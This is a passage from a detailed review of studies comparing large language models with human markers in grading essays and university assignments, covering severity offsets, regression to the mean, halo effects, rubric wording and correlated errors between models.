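| Variation from one attempt to the next | 43 | Yes |

Averaging nine attempts divides the last figure by three, to about 14 points, but leaves the others unchanged. If Sonnet 4.6's scores varied between attempts by the panel's average, its RMSE would be about 246 points with one attempt, 243 with three and 242 with an unlimited number.

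The models' scores varied little between attempts at grading the same essay. For nine of the models, at least 80% of the variance in scores from a single attempt reflected consistent differences between essays, and the other three reached that level with two attempts. Much of the remaining variation came from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Sunkavalli used 0.7, a typical value. Setting it to zero removed 38% to 100% of the variation, depending on the model, but changed no model's average score by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

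Even with three attempts averaged, the best model on each ASAP task was usually less accurate than a second human rater. On task 1 its RMSE was 0.85, while the two human raters' scores differed by 0.63 on the same measure. On task 7 the figures were 3.54 and 1.88. A model did better only on task 8, with 2.63 against 2.74.

### Sorting by one rater and checking against the other

On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points higher than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. But regression to the mean exaggerates this pattern, because the essays were sorted by the same human scores that the models' scores were compared with.

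The ASAP essays have two human scores each, so Sunkavalli could group them by rater 1's scores and measure the models' offsets from rater 2's scores. A model that grades like rater 2 should have the same offset in every group. If a model's offset falls as essay quality rises, the model is too generous to weak essays relative to strong ones.

On tasks 1 and 7, the offsets of all eleven models fell as essay quality rose. The median slope was −0.72 on task 1, where scores span 5 points, and −3.28 on task 7, where they span 12. Task 2 showed no such pattern. On task 8, a long narrative whose scores span 25 points, the median slope was +2.04, so the models were harsher on weak essays than on strong ones.

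This rules out regression to the mean as the explanation for tasks 1 and 7, but it doesn't show that the models used too little of the scale. Suppose a model's scores are as spread out as rater 2's, but their correlation with rater 1's scores is 0.50, while rater 2's is 0.72. If rater 1 scored a group of essays one standard deviation above average, rater 2 would put them 0.72 standard deviations above average and the model only 0.50. The model would seem too harsh on good essays even though its scores were as spread out as rater 2's. Weak agreement and a narrow spread can both produce a falling slope, and both lower good writers' marks.

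The same reasoning may explain the reversal on task 8, where the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with rater 1's, while rater 2's had a correlation of only 0.62. A model that agrees with rater 1 more closely than rater 2 does can also separate rater 1's low-scored and high-scored essays more sharply, which would make the slope positive.

### Who set the standard for the Brazilian essays

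The essays and scores in the audit come from two public websites where students submit practice work. Marinho and colleagues collected them and converted the sites' marks to the ENEM scale. Each essay has one set of scores, with no record of who gave them. In the official ENEM, at least two certified raters score each essay independently, and a third may review it if their scores are too far apart. Rossman, Silveira and Mauá (2026), in *Evaluating Automated Scoring Models on Official ENEM Essays*, point out that such sites don't disclose how they collect, grade and publish essays. Barbosa, Silveira and Mauá (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Large Language Models*, chose not to use one site's scores and relied on two experts instead.

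Those experts had regraded the site's essays for an earlier study, *A New Benchmark for Automatic Essay Scoring in Portuguese* (Silveira, Barbosa and Mauá, 2024). One expert's totals differed from the site's by more than 100 points on 72% of the essays, and the other's on 66%. The two experts differed from each other by that much on only 37%. Their RMSEs against the site's scores were 264 and 238 points, and Sonnet 4.6's RMSE against the reference in the audit was 243. The essays were not the same, but the experts' results show that a competent human grader can differ this much from a practice site's scores.

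The other site supplied 3,772 of the 4,570 essays in the original collection, and its scores may be too high. Silveira and colleagues found that 74% of its essays scored 160 points for formal Portuguese, compared with 20% of essays in the 2022 exam. They suggest that weak essays may be missing from the site or that its graders may be generous. The skew is much smaller in the original Essay-BR data, where 29% of all essays scored 160 points, so its effect on the audit is unclear.

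None of this changes the comparisons between models. Sunkavalli recalculated severity relative to the average of the twelve models instead of the human scores, and both the order and the 219-point spread stayed the same. The finding that eleven of the twelve were too harsh is less certain. If the practice sites scored essays 60 points higher than official raters would, for example, five of the twelve would be lenient by the official standard and Nova Pro would nearly match it.

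### Ten older models and two certified raters

Jiao and colleagues' study of 30 students of Chinese is much smaller, but its human standard is clearer because two certified raters scored every story and email the students wrote. The table shows, in logits, how much more severe each model was than the two raters' average. The analytic figures combine scores for task completion, delivery and language use.

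| Model | Holistic scores | Analytic scores |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

On the analytic scores, every model was more severe than both human raters. This agrees with the audit, but the estimates have standard errors of about 0.1 logits, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. All ten models are also now old. The rater who provided the models' guidance and examples was usually the stricter of the two, which may have made the models harsher.

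Severity also depended on the criterion. DeepSeek V3 was only 0.1 logits more severe than people on task completion but 1.2 logits more severe on language use. Newer versions were sometimes more severe here too. On the holistic scores, ChatGPT 4 was 0.4 logits more severe than ChatGPT 3.5, and Gemini 2.0 was 1.0 logits more severe than Gemini 1.5.

The models stand out less from people in this study than on the ASAP essays. The two human raters, known individuals with the same certificate, had average holistic scores that differed by about 7% of the range, and the ten models' averages spanned about 18% of it. On ASAP, the averages of "rater 1" and "rater 2" differ by only about 1%.

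## British university assignments: marks raised in one study and lowered in another

Most of the essays discussed so far were short pieces by school students. University assignments are longer, count towards a degree and are often marked by a single academic. Two studies compared LLMs with academics at British universities. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found that ChatGPT usually gave higher marks than people. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found that three models all gave lower marks. In both studies the models' marks were less spread out than people's, as they marked weak work up and strong work down.

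British universities mark from 0 to 100. A mark of 70 or more is a First, the 60s are an upper second, the 50s a lower second and the 40s a Third, so ten marks are worth a whole degree class.

### Fifty bioscience essays

Kay and colleagues chose 50 first-year essays of about 1,500 words from a pool of 450, using the original marks to include both weak and strong work. Each student had answered one of 21 questions and kept a log of how they researched and wrote the essay. One academic had marked each submission on seven criteria, and a weighted average gave the overall mark. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked the same criteria, and the researchers applied the same weights.

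The models worked under four conditions. The table shows the offsets for the overall mark, on which the human average was 66.1.

| Condition | What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The rubric and an essay | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| B | The rubric and all the essays, one after another in the same chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| C | The rubric, the essays and human marks | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
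| D | The rubric, the essays, human marks and the markers' feedback | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

Seven of the eight averages were above the human one, although GPT-4o's +1.2 could be due to chance. The largest change came from putting the essays in one chat, which a lecturer might not think of as part of the prompt. It raised GPT-5.1's average by 10.9 marks, more than a degree class, and GPT-4o's by 5.9. Random variation can't account for this. When the models marked 15 of the essays five times each in condition A, the marks for the same essay typically had a standard deviation of only 1.5 for GPT-4o and 2.0 for GPT-5.1. Kay and colleagues suspect that the marks drifted upwards as the chat went on, but they didn't compare early marks with late ones. In condition A, which is the closest to Corsi and colleagues' procedure, GPT-5.1 was severe too.

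The marks were also least spread out in condition B. Across the conditions, the spread of the models' marks was between 28% and 76% of the human spread. The estimates imply a standard deviation of about 6 marks for people and less than 2 for GPT-5.1 in condition B, so it gave nearly every essay about the same mark.

GPT-4o's marks were further off on individual criteria than overall. It marked content 16.1 marks too high in condition B and presentation 8 marks too low in condition A. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a weighted average, so an overall mark can look plausible even when the marks for individual criteria are inaccurate.

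Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reported that an AI grade and a human grade for one essay were 40 marks apart. In the study itself, that gap is for one criterion, organisation, and the gaps in overall marks ran from −24 to +21. Organisation may also have counted for little. *Marking the markers* (Rutherford, Pritchard and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same assignment and gives organisation 5% of the total. On that weighting, a 40-mark error in organisation would change the overall mark by two marks.

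### 761 psychology assignments

Corsi and colleagues used 761 pieces of psychology work from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, including examination essays, coursework essays, research reports and case studies. According to *AI in University Assessment*, a report by the same project, OPRAISE, the work came from 125 student volunteers, about six pieces each. The sample is therefore less varied than its size suggests.

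GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each piece in a separate call, without scored examples. The researchers used 153 pieces to choose a prompt for each model and the other 608 to measure the results. The table gives each model's offset in marks, with its QWK in brackets.

| Model | Cambridge | Manchester Metropolitan | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −4.2 (0.49) | −3.4 (0.33) | −3.7 (0.41) |
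| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 (0.61) | −2.8 (0.28) | −2.9 (0.35) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.1 (0.48) | −1.8 (0.32) | −0.8 (0.38) |

Every model marked too low at every university. Only Gemini's offset stayed within the usual limit of 0.15 standard deviations, and only at Cambridge and Nottingham. No model reached the usual minimum QWK of 0.70 at any university. The offset also depended on the type of work. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models' combined marks were 6.0 too low on research and lab reports but only 1.4 too low on coursework essays, where Gemini's offset was almost zero.

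These averages are small beside the errors at either end of the scale.

| Human mark | Average machine mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50 to 59 | +2.9 |
| 60 to 64 | −1.7 |
| 65 to 69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

For each ten-mark increase in the human mark, the models' combined mark rose by only 2.7 on average. On the line fitted to these marks, work that people marked at 72 would get about 63 from the models, and work would need a human mark of about 97 to get 70 from them. Some assignments will have scored above the line, but the models would have given a typical First an upper second.

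Kay and colleagues report an even flatter line, on which an essay that people marked at 50 would get about 66 and one they marked at 80 would get about 67. If this is right, the language models hardly distinguished the weakest essays from the strongest, and their lack of agreement with people was a bigger problem than the narrow spread of their marks. But the line pools all the criteria and conditions. It would also be too flat if the analysis adjusted for general differences in essay quality, as the study's main statistical model did, because the adjustment would have absorbed some of the agreement between the language models and people.

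In Corsi and colleagues' study, the models' marks had between 0.46 and 0.83 of the spread of the human marks. If the models' marks were least-squares predictions of the human marks, that ratio would equal the correlation between the two. Gemini's ratio at Cambridge was 0.46, below its rank correlation of 0.58, so its marks were closer together than least squares would make them. Claude's ratio at Nottingham was 0.83, above its correlation of 0.46, so a least-squares fit would have moved its marks even closer to the middle.

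Agreement was best at Cambridge, where the average error was 5.2 marks, and worst at Manchester Metropolitan, where it was 8.3. Manchester Metropolitan had more very good and very weak work, on which the models did worst, but this explains only about 12% of the gap. Even on work that people had given marks in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The assignments, the students' writing or the reliability of the human marks could explain the rest, but the study can't separate them.

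### What one human mark can support

Both studies treat a human mark as the correct answer, though two academics often give the same work different marks. Corsi and colleagues quote two published estimates of how closely markers agree. Dracup (1997) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on the compulsory units of a psychology degree, and lower ones on optional units. Laming (1990) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 for university examination answers. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) describes an experiment in which Newstead and Dennis had 14 experienced psychology examiners mark the same six scripts. One examiner gave an essay 50 and another gave the same essay 85.

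Rutherford and colleagues offer the closest comparison for the bioscience essays. Six academics, with 0 to 27 years of marking experience, independently marked 25 essays. Their overall marks for the same essay often differed by 10 or more, and their marks on a single criterion sometimes differed by more than 20. One of the six remarked that they mostly agreed on the feedback but differed on the mark. More than 100 members of staff had marked the original assignment, so the 50 human marks in Kay and colleagues' study probably came from dozens of people, some harsher than others.

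The average gap between the model's marks and the human marks can still be meaningful when individual markers differ, because harsh and lenient markers largely cancel out over 50 essays, and even more so over 608. But a larger sample can't remove a tendency shared by the whole department, such as a reluctance to give marks above 75.

The errors at the two ends of the scale are harder to interpret, because of regression to the mean. Suppose a second academic marks with the same average and spread as the first, and their marks have a correlation of r. Work that the first put ten marks above average will get, on average, 10r above average from the second. The models' combined marks put it 2.7 above average. The share of the models' pull towards the middle that a second person would also show is therefore

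(10 − 10r) / (10 − 2.7)

This is about 73% if r is 0.47, 38% if it is 0.72 and 10% if it is 0.93. So some of the 12-mark shortfall on first-class work is real, but the data don't show whether most of it is. The problem is worse for the bioscience essays, because the researchers chose them for their high and low marks and then used the same marks as the reference. Choosing essays this way favours those that a marker had over-marked or under-marked.

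Marking error also limits how closely any machine's marks can match a person's. If two markers' marks correlate at r, a grader that measured true quality perfectly would correlate at √r with either marker. That limit is 0.69 for an r of 0.47, and 0.85 for an r of 0.72. GPT-5.4's rank correlation of 0.67 at Cambridge is close to the lower limit. At Manchester Metropolitan, the three models' correlations were between 0.34 and 0.43. Marking error alone would explain those only if the correlation between two academics' marks there were below about 0.2.

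The psychology marks were moderated. *Report Exploring First and Second Marker Agreement in Dissertation Assessments* describes moderation as a process in which another assessor checks a sample of the grades. The University of York's *How is my work marked?* says that if the second marker approves the standard of marking, the first marker's grades stand, so each moderated mark is still one person's. In some forms of double marking, the second marker can see the first mark and may be swayed by it. For its third-year literature surveys, York has two people mark without seeing each other's marks and then agree on a result, which gives a better reference.

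Neither British study had two separate marks for each assignment. Averaging two independent marks raises their reliability from r to 2r/(1 + r), for example from 0.47 to 0.64 or from 0.72 to 0.84. With two marks, the researchers could also have sorted the work by one and measured the models' errors against the other, as Sunkavalli did with the American essays.

A better rubric may not improve human marking much. *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework* (Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick, 2026) compared two kinds of rubric on undergraduate essays and found that reliability depended on the marker's experience rather than the rubric. *Assessing the assessors* (Hasan and Jones, 2024) asked examiners at a British dental school to think aloud as they marked. All of them tended to rank essays against one another rather than judge each against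 the criteria. If this is common, a mark depends partly on the other essays in the batch, and a model that sees one essay at a time grades without access to them.

Having several people mark every essay would give a better standard, but it would take a long time. The six markers in Rutherford and colleagues' study also discussed each essay until they agreed on a mark, and needed three days for 25 essays. At that rate, six people would need about 91 working days, or more than four months, to mark 761 essays.

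### More rubric, worse marks

Corsi and colleagues tested 27 prompts, which combined three levels of rubric detail, three scoring strategies and three amounts of guidance about the expected spread of grades. The model received no rubric, a one-line description of each degree class with the names of the criteria, or the university's full rubric. It was told to give a mark directly, to judge each criterion before giving one overall mark, or to choose a degree class and then a mark within it.

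The table shows the RMSE, in marks, for the nine prompts without guidance about grades.

| Rubric | Strategy | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct | 11.68 | 9.84 | 9.34 |
| None | By criterion | 11.42 | 9.87 | 9.20 |
| None | Class first | 11.06 | 10.35 | 9.34 |
| Short | Direct | 11.24 | 9.81 | 9.19 |
| Short | By criterion | 11.30 | 9.22 | 8.86 |
| Short | Class first | 11.05 | 9.77 | 9.22 |
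| Full | Direct | 10.93 | 11.86 | 9.20 |
| Full | By criterion | 10.74 | 10.52 | 8.95 |
| Full | Class first | 11.08 | 10.28 | 9.15 |

The full rubric raised Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks across all 27 prompts, compared with no rubric. The RMSE rose most, by about 2.4 marks, when Gemini gave a mark directly. It rose by about 1.3 when Gemini judged each criterion first and by about 0.9 when it chose a class first. A long rubric may only distract a model that has no procedure for using it, but the researchers didn't test this.

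In the table, Claude did slightly better with the full rubric, but the advantage disappeared over the whole set of prompts. Its marks depended more on the strategy than on the rubric, and choosing a class first gave the best results overall. GPT-5.4's best and worst prompts differed by only 0.7 marks. The researchers went on to use prompts with no rubric for Claude and Gemini and the short rubric for GPT-5.4.

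These results don't necessarily contradict Kucia and colleagues' finding that a full rubric made every model less harsh on American school essays, because the two studies measured different things. Corsi and colleagues report how the rubric changed the size of the errors, not whether it moved marks up or down. The comparison also differs because even their shortest prompt gave the model some idea of the standard to apply, by telling it that it was an experienced examiner at a named university marking undergraduate work.

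The best prompt also varied by university. Gemini's best prompt overall had no rubric, but its best prompt at Cambridge had the full rubric, and the prompt chosen for Gemini ranked only 18th of 27 there. This variation is weaker evidence than the differences between models, because the Cambridge ranking is based on 27 essays, and Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt may rank first at one university by chance. GPT-5.4's prompts all performed about equally well, so chance alone would change their order from one university to the next.

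### Three models with much the same errors

Corsi and colleagues tried four ways of combining the three models' marks, and none reliably beat the best single model. Averaging the marks would cancel many of the errors if the models' errors were unrelated.

All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors had been independent. They all gave marks below the human mark on 43.3% of the assignments and above it on 20.1%. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.90 to 0.93.

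If three graders have equally large errors, averaging their marks multiplies the typical error by √((1 + 2c)/3), where c is the correlation between their errors. This would reduce the typical error by 42% if the errors were independent (c = 0), but by only about 3% with correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. The actual reduction was very close to 3%. The three models had RMSEs of 9.5 to 9.6 marks, and their average had an RMSE of 9.3 marks.

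Some of the shared error may come from the human marks. Each error is a machine mark minus the same human mark, so if an academic gives an essay ten marks too many, all three models will appear to under-mark it, even if their marks are correct. Corsi and colleagues therefore also compared the models' errors on work with the same human mark, and the correlations were still 0.74 to 0.78. This shows that the models' marks have something in common that the human mark doesn't reflect, which could be a shared bias or a real difference in quality that the marker missed.

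The models' agreement with one another is no guide to accuracy, since it was highest at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with people. Although the models' marks were highly correlated, OPRAISE reports that all three chose the same degree class for only 56% of the work. A lecturer could not have used the models' confidence to find the doubtful marks either, because each model reported nearly the same confidence for everything, and GPT-5.4 was slightly more confident when its error was larger.

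### What the models responded to in the writing

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as vocabulary range, sentence length, spelling errors and word count. Individually, 20 of these correlated reliably with the models' combined marks, but only five did with human marks. The five were the use of uncommon words, two measures of readability, grammar errors and spelling errors.

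Many of the features overlap, so the researchers condensed them into six components and estimated how each was related to marks after allowing for differences between the universities. The table gives the change in marks for a one-unit increase in each of the three components that mattered. The models' marks were only a little over half as spread out as the human marks, so a one-mark difference was larger relative to the spread. The last column adjusts for this by rescaling the models' figures to the human spread.

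| Component | Human marks | Machine marks | Machine marks, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and density of information | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| Richness of vocabulary | 0.58 | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| Sentence complexity | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.6 |

The models' marks were more closely related to vocabulary and sentence complexity than people's marks were. The difference on length is doubtful, because part of the spread in the human marks is marking error. Allowing for that error could reduce the figures in the last column by about a quarter, which would bring the figure for length close to the human one.

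Corsi and colleagues report no detectable link between sentence complexity and the marks people gave. But the 95% interval for the human figure runs from about −0.3 to +0.3, so academics may have rewarded complex sentences a little. The true interval is probably wider, because each student wrote several assignments and the analysis treats them as independent.

Together, the six components and the university explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined machine marks, 32% to 37% for each model separately, and 11.1% for human marks. Random marking error would lower the human figure, but even if the correlation between two markers were only 0.47, the corrected figure would be about 24%, still below the machine figures. Machine marks followed 29 of the 33 features more closely than human marks did at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but only 14 at Nottingham.

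The result for length differs from the one for American school essays, where the open-weight models' scores followed length much less closely than people's did. The difference comes mainly from the human markers. In the ASAP 2.0 sample, human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with word count, but word count was not among the five features that correlated reliably with the academics' marks. A model that gives length moderate weight will therefore seem to undervalue it compared with school raters, but to value it about as much as university markers do, or slightly more.

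Some credit for good prose is legitimate, because all three universities list style, structure and presentation among their criteria. These correlations can't show whether the models gave it too much weight, because students who write complex sentences with a wide vocabulary may also argue better, in ways that a hurried marker overlooks. Researchers could test whether the complexity itself earned marks by having the models mark the same assignment before and after an editor simplified its sentences.

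## Separate scores for language and content: German and second-language essays

As with the British bioscience essays, the overall offset can be small even when errors on particular criteria are large. On a set of German school stories graded from 1 to 6, OpenAI's o1 scored plot logic 1.26 points higher than teachers did and spelling 0.52 points lower. Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar about a point too low on one collection of English learners' essays, and content at roughly the human level on another. But models don't always score content leniently and language strictly, and researchers have hardly tested the explanations for this pattern.

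### Twenty German stories

Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI grade your essays?*, collected 20 stories that pupils in Years 7 and 8 had written for assessment at two German secondary schools. The Year 7 pupils based theirs on Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and the Year 8 pupils on paintings by Edward Hopper. Thirty-seven teachers scored the stories on nine specific criteria and gave an overall judgement. Between three and seven teachers scored each story, and the average of their scores is the human reference score.

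Five LLMs scored each story ten times. The prompt told them to act as a teacher, said that a 13-year-old had written the text and listed the criteria, but included no scored examples. The table shows the teachers' averages and each model's offset. (The study's "GPT-4" is GPT-4o.)

| Criterion | Teachers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 3.61 | +0.49 | +0.79 | +1.35 | +0.28 | +0.58 |
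| Introduction | 3.85 | +0.49 | +0.60 | +1.02 | −0.08 | +0.68 |
| Main part | 3.77 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +1.01 | +0.05 | +0.56 |
| Conclusion | 3.76 | +0.38 | +0.44 | +0.78 | −0.05 | +0.91 |
| Plot logic | 3.93 | +0.20 | +0.88 | +1.26 | −0.08 | +0.64 |
| Imagery and description | 3.99 | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.79 | −0.16 | +0.55 |
| Direct speech and inner monologue | 3.71 | −0.21 | +0.09 | +0.71 | −0.31 | +0.64 |
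| Expression and sentence structure | 3.74 | −0.02 | +0.27 | +0.37 | −0.05 | +0.71 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3.43 | +0.37 | −0.08 | −0.52 | +0.19 | +0.97 |
| Overall judgement | 3.65 | +0.20 | +0.69 | +0.76 | −0.10 | +0.95 |

o1's offset on the overall judgement, +0.76, is almost the same as the average of its nine other offsets. But it averages +1.08 on the first five criteria, which concern content, and +0.34 on the four that concern language. A school that counted only expression and spelling, equally weighted, would find o1 level with its teachers, while one that counted only content would find it more than a point too generous.

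Pupils would also get a distorted picture of their own strengths. On average, the teachers scored spelling half a point lower than plot logic, while o1 scored it 2.3 points lower.

Seßler and colleagues report no significant difference between o1's and the teachers' spelling scores (p = 0.14), and they conclude that LLMs match teachers best on language. However, their test assumes that the two sets of scores came from different stories, when o1 and the teachers graded the same 20 and their spelling scores had a rank correlation of 0.81. With the scores paired by story, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15 points, so the gap of 0.52 is unlikely to be due to chance. o1 ranked the stories in much the same order as the teachers did but graded them more strictly on average.

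Llama 3's scores were close to random, although it looks like the best-calibrated model in the table. When it scored the same story ten times, the scores agreed no better than chance, and its overall judgements had a correlation of 0.09 with the teachers'. Scoring the stories by rolling a die would give an average of 3.5, only 0.15 points below the teachers' average. Mixtral was just as inconsistent but tended to give higher scores.

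### The halo effect

Criterion scores are useful only if the grader judges each criterion separately. In the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920, a general impression influences judgements of particular qualities. For example, a teacher who likes a story may score its punctuation too high. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) notes that the effect can occur even when there is enough evidence to judge the qualities independently.

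In the German study, GPT-3.5's scores on different criteria rose and fell together, with nearly all correlations above 0.8, and GPT-4o's correlations were about 0.75 or more. The correlations were lower for o1 and for the teachers, and lower still for the two open-weight models. *AI as Essay Grader* (2025), a summary by the Technical University of Munich, describes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as forming a general impression and then scoring everything accordingly. Seßler and colleagues suggest that an early score can influence later ones, because the models wrote all ten scores in one reply and an LLM's next word depends on what it has already written.

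Random error complicates these comparisons because it weakens correlations. Seßler and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 and Mixtral may have assessed each criterion more independently, but scores that are mostly noise would also correlate weakly. The teachers' correlations may also be lower partly because each of their scores averages about five opinions, which often differed, while each GPT score averages ten fairly consistent attempts.

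A grader can show a halo effect and still be more lenient on some criteria than others. GPT-4o's scores on different criteria rose and fell together from story to story, but its offsets ranged from −0.08 on spelling to +0.88 on plot logic. A grader can take a point off every essay's grammar score and still let its overall impression of each essay decide which ones score higher on grammar.

Scores for different criteria can also correlate without a halo effect, since people who write complex sentences well often argue well too. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) examined this in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* with 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. They combined the scores of the 12 most consistent raters out of 80 and adjusted for rater severity. The resulting overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.993 with the scores for complexity of language and 0.976 with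 those for willingness to communicate.

When human scores are this closely linked, a model can seem to assess a criterion when it isn't doing so. When Bannò and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to score complexity, its scores correlated at 0.85 with the human complexity scores. When they asked for an overall score instead, the correlation with those same complexity scores was 0.93. For willingness to communicate, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.91. Individual human raters showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

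Bannò and colleagues therefore set a harder test, in which graders had to identify the criteria on which a writer was unusually weak or strong compared with that writer's own average. On a measure where random guessing scores about 12 out of 100, GPT-4.1 scored 34 for weaknesses and 32 for strengths, while a single human rater scored 31 and 35. The model was about as good as one person at describing a writer's profile, and neither was very good. This test can't show whether GPT-4.1 was lenient, because it first standardises each grader's scores, which removes any overall tendency to mark high or low.

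Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model to try to separate halo from real links between criteria. The model accounts for quality, severity and difficulty, and a correlation across criteria in the unexplained part of the scores suggests a halo. On the Brazilian essays, the average of these remaining correlations ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite.

Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that LLMs had at least as much halo as trained raters, but the LLMs and the raters had scored different essays with different rubrics. When LLMs and people scored the same American essays on the same criteria, the median LLM had less halo than either human rater. On one task it had 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the raters, and on another it had 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. But the same raters' figures had been between 0 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without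 the LLMs. Sunkavalli leaves the question open because the measure is so sensitive to the analysis.

One remedy that worked was to request a score for each criterion separately. When six of the cheaper models rescored 125 Brazilian essays this way, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate requests stop one score from influencing the next, although each score can still reflect a general impression of the essay. Sunkavalli doesn't report whether they also changed how severely the models graded.

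### Grammar scores for English learners

Kucia and colleagues tested five open-weight models on American school essays and on two collections that give each essay a separate score for each criterion. ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by learners of English, scored on six criteria. DREsS has 8,487 essays written in English as a foreign language, scored on three. About three-quarters of the DREsS essays come from older datasets whose scores its creators converted to a common rubric, so its human scores follow a less uniform standard. Both collections use a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

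The table shows each model's offset, averaged over the criteria, for a short prompt that named the criteria without describing them and for a prompt with the full rubric.

| Model | ELLIPSE, short prompt | ELLIPSE, full rubric | DREsS, short prompt | DREsS, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.66 | −0.83 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −1.06 | −1.04 | −0.39 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.04 | −1.16 | −0.64 | −0.85 |
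| gpt-oss-120b | −1.57 | −1.49 | −1.33 | −1.49 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −1.39 | −1.27 | −1.11 | −1.29 |

All five models graded both collections severely. Kucia and colleagues give offsets for individual criteria only for Llama 3.1 70B, the least severe model.

| Collection | Criterion | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| ELLIPSE | Syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 |
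| ELLIPSE | Vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| ELLIPSE | Phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 |
| ELLIPSE | Conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 |
| ELLIPSE | Grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 |
| DREsS | Content | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| DREsS | Organisation | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| DREsS | Language | −0.50 | −0.62 |

With the short prompt, Llama scored both grammar and conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) a full point too low. That is about 1.5 standard deviations of the human scores, or ten times the usual limit. On DREsS, the average offset was only −0.19, but it combined slightly lenient content scores with clearly severe language scores.

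The full rubric made every model less harsh on American school essays, but it made all five harsher on DREsS and two of the five harsher on ELLIPSE. For Llama 3.1 70B on ELLIPSE, it mainly lowered the scores that had been closest to the human ones. Cohesion scores fell by 0.43 points while grammar scores rose by 0.09, so the model became more evenly harsh across the different scores.

Kucia and colleagues conclude that short prompts generally work better when a model has to score several criteria at once, perhaps because long descriptions give the model too many competing demands. Their results support this on DREsS, where the short prompt gave every model a higher QWK. On ELLIPSE, the short prompt clearly helped only Llama 3.1 70B, whose QWK was 0.32 with the short prompt and 0.24 with the rubric. The other four models had QWKs of about 0.2 or less with either prompt.

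Studies of whole-essay scores don't always find that models grade language learners more harshly than people do. According to *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) trained GPT-3.5 on 2,640 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and tested it on 880 others. It was more lenient than human raters towards all four language groups, especially German speakers. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) found that LLMs and a traditional trained scorer both differed from human scores for English learners, and that the trained scorer differed more overall.

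### Connectors in graduate students' writing

The pattern was different for more advanced writers. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) used 141 literature reviews by 51 graduate students at Canadian universities who wrote in English as a second language. The students' average proficiency was equivalent to band 7 out of 9 on IELTS, another English test. Experienced English teachers and three LLMs scored the reviews from 1 to 10 on nine criteria.

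The table shows average scores when the models answered a separate prompt for each criterion. The second column gives the range of averages for the three people who scored the most reviews. They scored 141, 106 and 93 reviews, so the comparison with the models is approximate.

| Criterion | Three people | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | 6.7–7.8 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
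| Use of sources and citation | 6.5–7.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Introduction, body and conclusion | 6.9–7.9 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Logical structure | 7.0–7.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| Content and clarity of ideas | 7.1–7.8 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Flow of ideas | 7.1–7.9 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Use of connectors | 7.2–8.1 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Grammar and sentence structure | 7.2–7.7 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
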